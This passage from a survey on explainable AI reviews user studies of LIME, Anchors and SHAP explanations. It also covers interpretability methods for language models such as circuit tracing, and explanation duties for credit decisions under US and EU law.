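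The advantage of Anchors over LIME disappears in this study, as one would expect from the total number of correct predictions in the earlier one. One of the altered reviews shows why a precise rule may not help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. After edits that changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", it rated the sentence as negative. The Anchors rule for the original, that "bittersweet" guarantees a positive rating, no longer applied, so it gave no reason to expect either output. LIME included the three edited words, but with weights so small that the edits seemed unlikely to matter. Across all methods, only seven of 13 answers were correct after people saw explanations.

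Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Higher ratings did not predict correct answers. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. Asking people whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

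### Overrating one's grasp of the whole model

People may also believe that a few local explanations have taught them how the whole model works. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with 40 people supervised over video calls and 107 unsupervised online workers. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. They saw a table of 16 loan applications with a random forest's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colours showed the SHAP attribution of each feature. Participants could load more applications and query the model with an invented applicant.

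Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. The online workers averaged 4.33 after seeing outputs alone and 4.75 after exploring the explanations. They then described the model in writing and answered eight questions about its outputs, which barely changed their ratings. After they saw their results, the average fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 72% of the online workers and 63% of the supervised group lowered their rating.

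The lower ratings were more accurate. The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the online workers 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. The model used only seven features with a few possible values each, so only 384 different applicants were possible.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. They noticed that features interacted, but often misjudged how much. Some wrongly expected first-order behaviour from a model with interactions. They assumed that the effect of a feature, such as the number of dependents, always runs in one direction, and called the model illogical when the direction changed.

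This is good evidence that people were overconfident, but it doesn't show that local explanations make people worse at predicting a model. Everyone who took the test had already seen explanations, and no group received a global explanation for comparison. The random forest might be hard to learn from any kind of explanation.

### Telling readers what an explanation cannot answer

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) directly measures whether readers recognise the limits of an explanation. It began with nine interviews about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine participants could tell from SHAP attributions which features had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also took the attributions to show what would happen if a feature changed, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules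 out. All nine assumed that a curve showing how one applicant's score varied with a feature would hold for other applicants.

Showing several kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed.

In an online experiment with 316 people, one group saw an explanation with a brief note on what it conveys. A second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied another explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then answered ten test questions without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often participants recognised this.

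| Explanation | Brief note only | Limits explained | Limits explained and another explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve for one feature | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Each condition had 51 to 54 participants, and all the differences between neighbouring columns are statistically significant. Accuracy on the questions that SHAP attributions could answer rose from 67.6% with the note to about 80% with either chatbot, so the chatbots did not simply teach people to always choose "cannot tell".

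The first group may have scored low partly because people tend to assume that test questions have answers. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least ten questions, so practice may explain some of their advantage. Xuan and colleagues did not separately test whether participants could predict the model's output, which is different from recognising that an explanation cannot answer a question.

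The "limits" in this study also cover more than the region of inputs where an explanation applies. Of the six unanswerable questions about SHAP attributions, two were about whether a finding held for all applicants, and four were about the effect of changing a feature. The published scores combine the two types, so they do not show which mistake was more common or which the chatbots corrected better.

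### Ranges instead of single values

An explanation can also state a region directly. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to an input that would change the output. A point counterfactual gives one altered input, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature. The researchers asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a model, and assigned each person to receive point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation.

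When participants could see the model's prediction, those with intervals estimated the true price significantly better than those without explanations. Participants then had to predict the model's output for new houses without explanations, and no group did significantly better than another.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are better for understanding the model, but their second result does not support this. The first result could have arisen because people with intervals trusted the model's visible prediction more. In a later task, they were indeed more likely to let the model make the estimate, at least when they had full information about the house. The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant either. As in Hase and Bansal's study, explanations did little to help people predict the model's output.

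### Separating format from locality

The rules in the Anchors study had a different format from LIME's weights and also came with a statement of where they applied, so the results can't show how much each difference contributed to the gain in precision. Hase and Bansal compared the same two formats but required an answer even where a rule did not apply, and found no clear difference. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues is better evidence for the value of stating an explanation's limits, because participants in all three conditions had the same type of explanation.

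To isolate the effect of format, a study should compare explanations that cover the same range of cases. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses global explanations for both formats because people tend to apply the same rules broadly instead of forming new ones for each case. If people apply local rules just as broadly, they may overlook a rule's conditions when the rule is long or hard to check.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that adding global explanations to local ones improved understanding or reduced excessive trust in some studies, but only added work in others. Global explanations tended to help with tasks such as judging the risk that someone will reoffend, where the link between the data and the prediction is hard to see. They helped less when people could check a local explanation by reading the text the model had classified.

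None of these experiments gave two groups the same linear explanation but showed only one group the region where it applies. GLEAMS would suit such a test because it returns the edges of each box-shaped region along with the coefficients, so researchers could hide the edges from half the participants.

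## Evidence from use: language models and decisions about individuals

Researchers who study a language model usually want to know how it works across many prompts, so explaining its output on one prompt is only a start. A loan applicant who has been refused wants to know about one decision, so she may not mind that the explanation applies only to her case.

### Removing words from a prompt

gSMILE applies LIME's idea of removing words to models that generate text. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, designed it for people who can use a commercial model but can't inspect its weights. gSMILE deletes or replaces words in the prompt, sends each altered prompt to the model, and compares the new output with the original one.

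Since the output is text instead of a number, the surrogate predicts a distance. Word mover's distance measures how far the words of one text would have to move to match those of another, in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. The distance δ between two prompts gives an altered prompt its weight, exp(−δ²/σ²). The distance Δ between the two outputs is what the surrogate has to predict:

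Δ ≈ θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θ_d z_d

As in LIME, each z records whether the altered prompt keeps a particular word. A heatmap then colours each word of the original prompt by its coefficient.

A distance has no direction, so a coefficient shows how much a word affects the output but not how the output changes. The surrogate also leaves out interactions. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in French twice. Deleting one request changes nothing, but deleting both moves the output by a distance of 1. If all four versions of the prompt have equal weight, least squares gives an intercept of 0.75 and a coefficient of −0.5 for each request. The surrogate therefore predicts a distance of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 when one request is deleted, instead of 0.

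Each coefficient belongs to a word in one prompt, so a new prompt needs a new fit and new generated outputs. Words outside the prompt have no coefficient. This is a problem for writing better prompts, one of the uses Dehghani and colleagues have in mind. They cite a result in which "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" raised accuracy on school maths problems to 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for a plainer instruction. A gSMILE explanation of the plainer prompt could not have shown that the added words would help.

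Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1, and report that its attributions were stable and reliable. Two of their choices weaken this evidence. Before fitting the surrogate, they drop alterations that had no statistically significant effect on the output. These alterations are evidence that the altered words do not matter, so dropping them can distort the coefficients. They also measure faithfulness by correlating attribution scores with the models' published benchmark accuracies. With three models, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and even a perfect correlation would not show that the highlighted words caused the output.

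### An exact linear mapping for one prompt

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) rewrites everything a model computes on one prompt as a linear calculation. This method requires the model's weights but no altered prompts.

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In many open models, each later step has the form A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) itself depends on the input. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records the values of A(x), and treats them as constants. This leaves one matrix J for each token, and together they give the output vector y that determines the next token:

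y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

The result matches the model's own output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

This precision applies only to the prompt in question. For example, the function x² also has the form A(x) · x, with A(x) = x. Fixing A at its value for x = 3 gives the line 3x, which matches x² at that point but has a slope of 3 instead of 6. At x = 3.1, the line gives 9.3, the tangent gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. The exact mapping is therefore worse than an ordinary gradient for describing a change. Golden calls the mapping "pointwise" linear, in contrast to a ReLU network, where one linear function covers a whole activation region.

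An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), warns that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance from the original input, but adds that this matters less for language models because users can enter only actual tokens, not points between them. The point is fair for very small changes, but changing one word still requires new matrices. Computing them takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens on a model with three billion parameters, so 1,000 prompts of that length would take nearly three hours.

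The matrices are also too large to read. Each one in that model has more than nine million entries, so the matrices for eight tokens have about 75 million in total. Golden extracts the few directions that account for most of each matrix and finds the words closest to them. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.1 8B predicts "Golden", and leading directions in its middle layers correspond to words such as "bridge", "exit" and "Oakland".

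The exact match is not informative by itself, because for any non-zero input vector and any output vector, some matrix turns the first into the second. But these matrices come from the model's own weights, and a pilot test suggests that they capture something meaningful. Golden took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" and blended their output into the processing of unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. A matrix from one prompt can therefore introduce a concept into another, but this doesn't show that the matrix explains how the model normally processes the second prompt.

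### Anthropic's local replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic also model the computation on one prompt, but they break it into steps that people can name. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. It uses millions of features, but only about 100 to 200 are active on a typical token. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or an instruction to say a word that starts with D.

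Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's. It also keeps the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, at their original values.

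Holding attention fixed removes an interaction. The information that a token receives is the product of an attention weight and some content, like the function xz used earlier. If x stays at 1, xz becomes z, which is linear but gives 3 at (3, 3), where xz is 9. Similarly, the local replacement model leaves out the effects of changes in attention.

The attribution graph shows how the features affect one another. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

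A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activity of s, and w is the effect of one unit of that activity on t's input. The incoming edges add up to t's total input, and t becomes active if this exceeds a threshold. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG", the graph has a path from each of the last three words to features for its first letter, and from there to the output.

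The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is because the corrections absorb everything the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues compare their replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away. They accept that the replacement and original models might reach the same output by different mechanisms.

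### Testing the graphs by intervention

To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model and looked for the effects that the graph predicted. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, the graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning would suggest.

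They also compared predicted and actual effects for many pairs of features. A feature's influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it from the original model, which is good evidence that the graphs capture real influences. The local replacement model as a whole was less accurate. One layer after an intervention, the changes in it had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the original model (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer, and the predicted size of the change could be very wrong.

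Even the successful tests were somewhat lenient. The case studies kept attention fixed during the interventions, as the graphs do, so they could not reveal effects that depend on attention. The researchers also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse.

Fixed attention made some graphs useless. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicted "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show that the model attended to that name because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

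A different problem is that the corrections have no incoming edges and no readable meaning. When a user disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

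### From one graph to a general account

Combining graphs from different prompts is hard because the same behaviour can involve different features each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the problem worse because their features were more specific.

The transcoder also has fixed connections between features, which could in principle describe the model on every prompt. But many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Giving more weight to features that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret, but this approach handles inhibition poorly. The clearest general account covered only the addition of numbers below 100. Most connections made sense once the researchers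 kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible sums. This account resembles a regional surrogate because it holds for many inputs within a narrow domain.

In 2026, researchers tried to build more general accounts by comparing or merging many single-prompt graphs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit (a graph of the components involved) for each of many sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Unlike Anthropic's graphs, these circuits explain why the model attends to a particular token, but do not trace what caused the MLP layers' outputs.

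In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more, smaller clusters according to the wording of the sentence. Franco and colleagues describe each cluster by its most typical circuit, much as ExplainReduce keeps a few local models out of hundreds. In GPT-2, both typical circuits use the same attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) to fetch the answer, but different signals guide it. One set of signals marks the name as the second item in a pair, and the other relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An account that listed only the shared components would leave out this difference.

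But different graphs can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search algorithm seems to have picked different subsets of interchangeable connections. In a control experiment, the same tests did detect a difference in small models that had learned two separate rules.

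A reader may therefore need fewer explanations than there are distinct graphs. This doesn't overturn Franco and colleagues' finding, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components, not the features inside them. The level of detail also mattered in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Removing a task's circuit of neurons or features damaged that task more than removing other tasks' circuits did, but this was not true for circuits of whole components.

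*Circuit-Diff* (2026) merges attribution graphs for several phrasings of one fact. It adds up each feature's scores within a phrasing, rescales them, and combines the resulting totals Φ across m phrasings with a power mean:

[ (1/m) · Σ Φ(p)^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ determines which features count as important. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one phrasing and zero on the rest. With ρ = ½, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, the first still gets 1, but the second gets 2. The method also discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. This removes noise, but it could remove a feature whose effect depends on the wording.

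The merged graph still covers only one fact. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that attribution graphs for broader concepts such as toxicity also overlap. Across 100 prompts per concept, the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is a weak comparison, though, because a random feature is unlikely to appear.

Grouping features with similar meanings might make graphs easier to compare. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand, but Patel, Zhang and Hu had a language model do it in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). They tested 100 prompts that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas before naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their method found a group for that step in 97. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model select interesting ones for people to examine.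 Explaining a single prompt now takes much less work, but someone still has to work out what the 1,000 graphs have in common.

### The case for explaining one decision

A refused loan applicant wants to know what counted against her. The lender applied its model f to her application once, so she does not need an explanation that covers 1,000 cases, and the curvature of f away from her application is irrelevant. A global surrogate could serve her worse than a local one, because it may be accurate for most applicants but wrong about her.

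In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. Both methods are local attributions with a baseline, and they can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

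| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 42 |

Compared with all applicants, one applicant falls short by 20 points on income and 15 on payment history, so income is the main reason she falls short. Compared with those who just passed, she falls short by 5 points on income and 12 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. Both answers are correct because they use different comparison groups.

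Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in making it. A local surrogate can help explain the main elements, and a bank can fit one even if it bought the model and can only query it. But a surrogate describes only the model, so it can't show whether a loan officer followed the score or overruled it.

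The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so it is unclear how far applicants can rely on it before then.

### When a correct reason does not help

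An applicant may also want to know what would get her approved. Suppose a model approves anyone who earns at least $30,000 and owes at most $10,000. She earns $25,000 and owes $15,000. If she is compared with an approved applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $5,000, Shapley values attribute half of the difference in outcome to income and half to debt. Both are reasons for the refusal. Yet if she raises her income to $40,000 and keeps her debt, the model will refuse her again, because the effect of each feature depends on the other. The explanation also omits both thresholds.

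Regulation B does not require the lender to fill this gap. According to its commentary, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Some reasons also describe things an applicant can't change quickly, or that change together. A better-paid job might raise her income but reset her length of time with an employer.

European data protection law may go further. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but suggested that it might be enough to describe how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant, the explanation could be that she would have been approved with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $10,000. The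 lender can check this with a single query to the model, which is more reliable than extrapolating from a slope. The explanation holds only while the model stays the same, and there may be other ways to get approved that the lender doesn't mention.

### What an auditor needs

Accurate explanations of every refusal can still hide a problem with the whole system. Suppose a lender requires an income of $30,000 in one district and $40,000 in another. An applicant in the second district who earns $35,000 is refused, and her letter gives her income as the reason. This is accurate, since a higher income would have led to approval. But applicants with the same income in the first district get the loan, so they have no refusal letters to compare with hers.

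If incomes in both districts are spread evenly between $20,000 and $60,000, the lender approves 75% of applicants in the first district and 50% in the second. An auditor needs these rates, which depend on the approvals as well as the refusals. Local explanations might still give a clue, as when LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". For example, part of the attribution could go to the district if the baseline were an applicant from the first district, but none would if the baseline were from the second.

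Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommended giving auditors more access to the model, which here would show whether its decisions depend on the district. The auditor could submit each application twice, changing only the district, and count how often the decision changes. If the model instead used a feature that correlates with the district, changing the district alone would have no effect. The auditor would then have to compare the approval rates and test the other features to find the cause.
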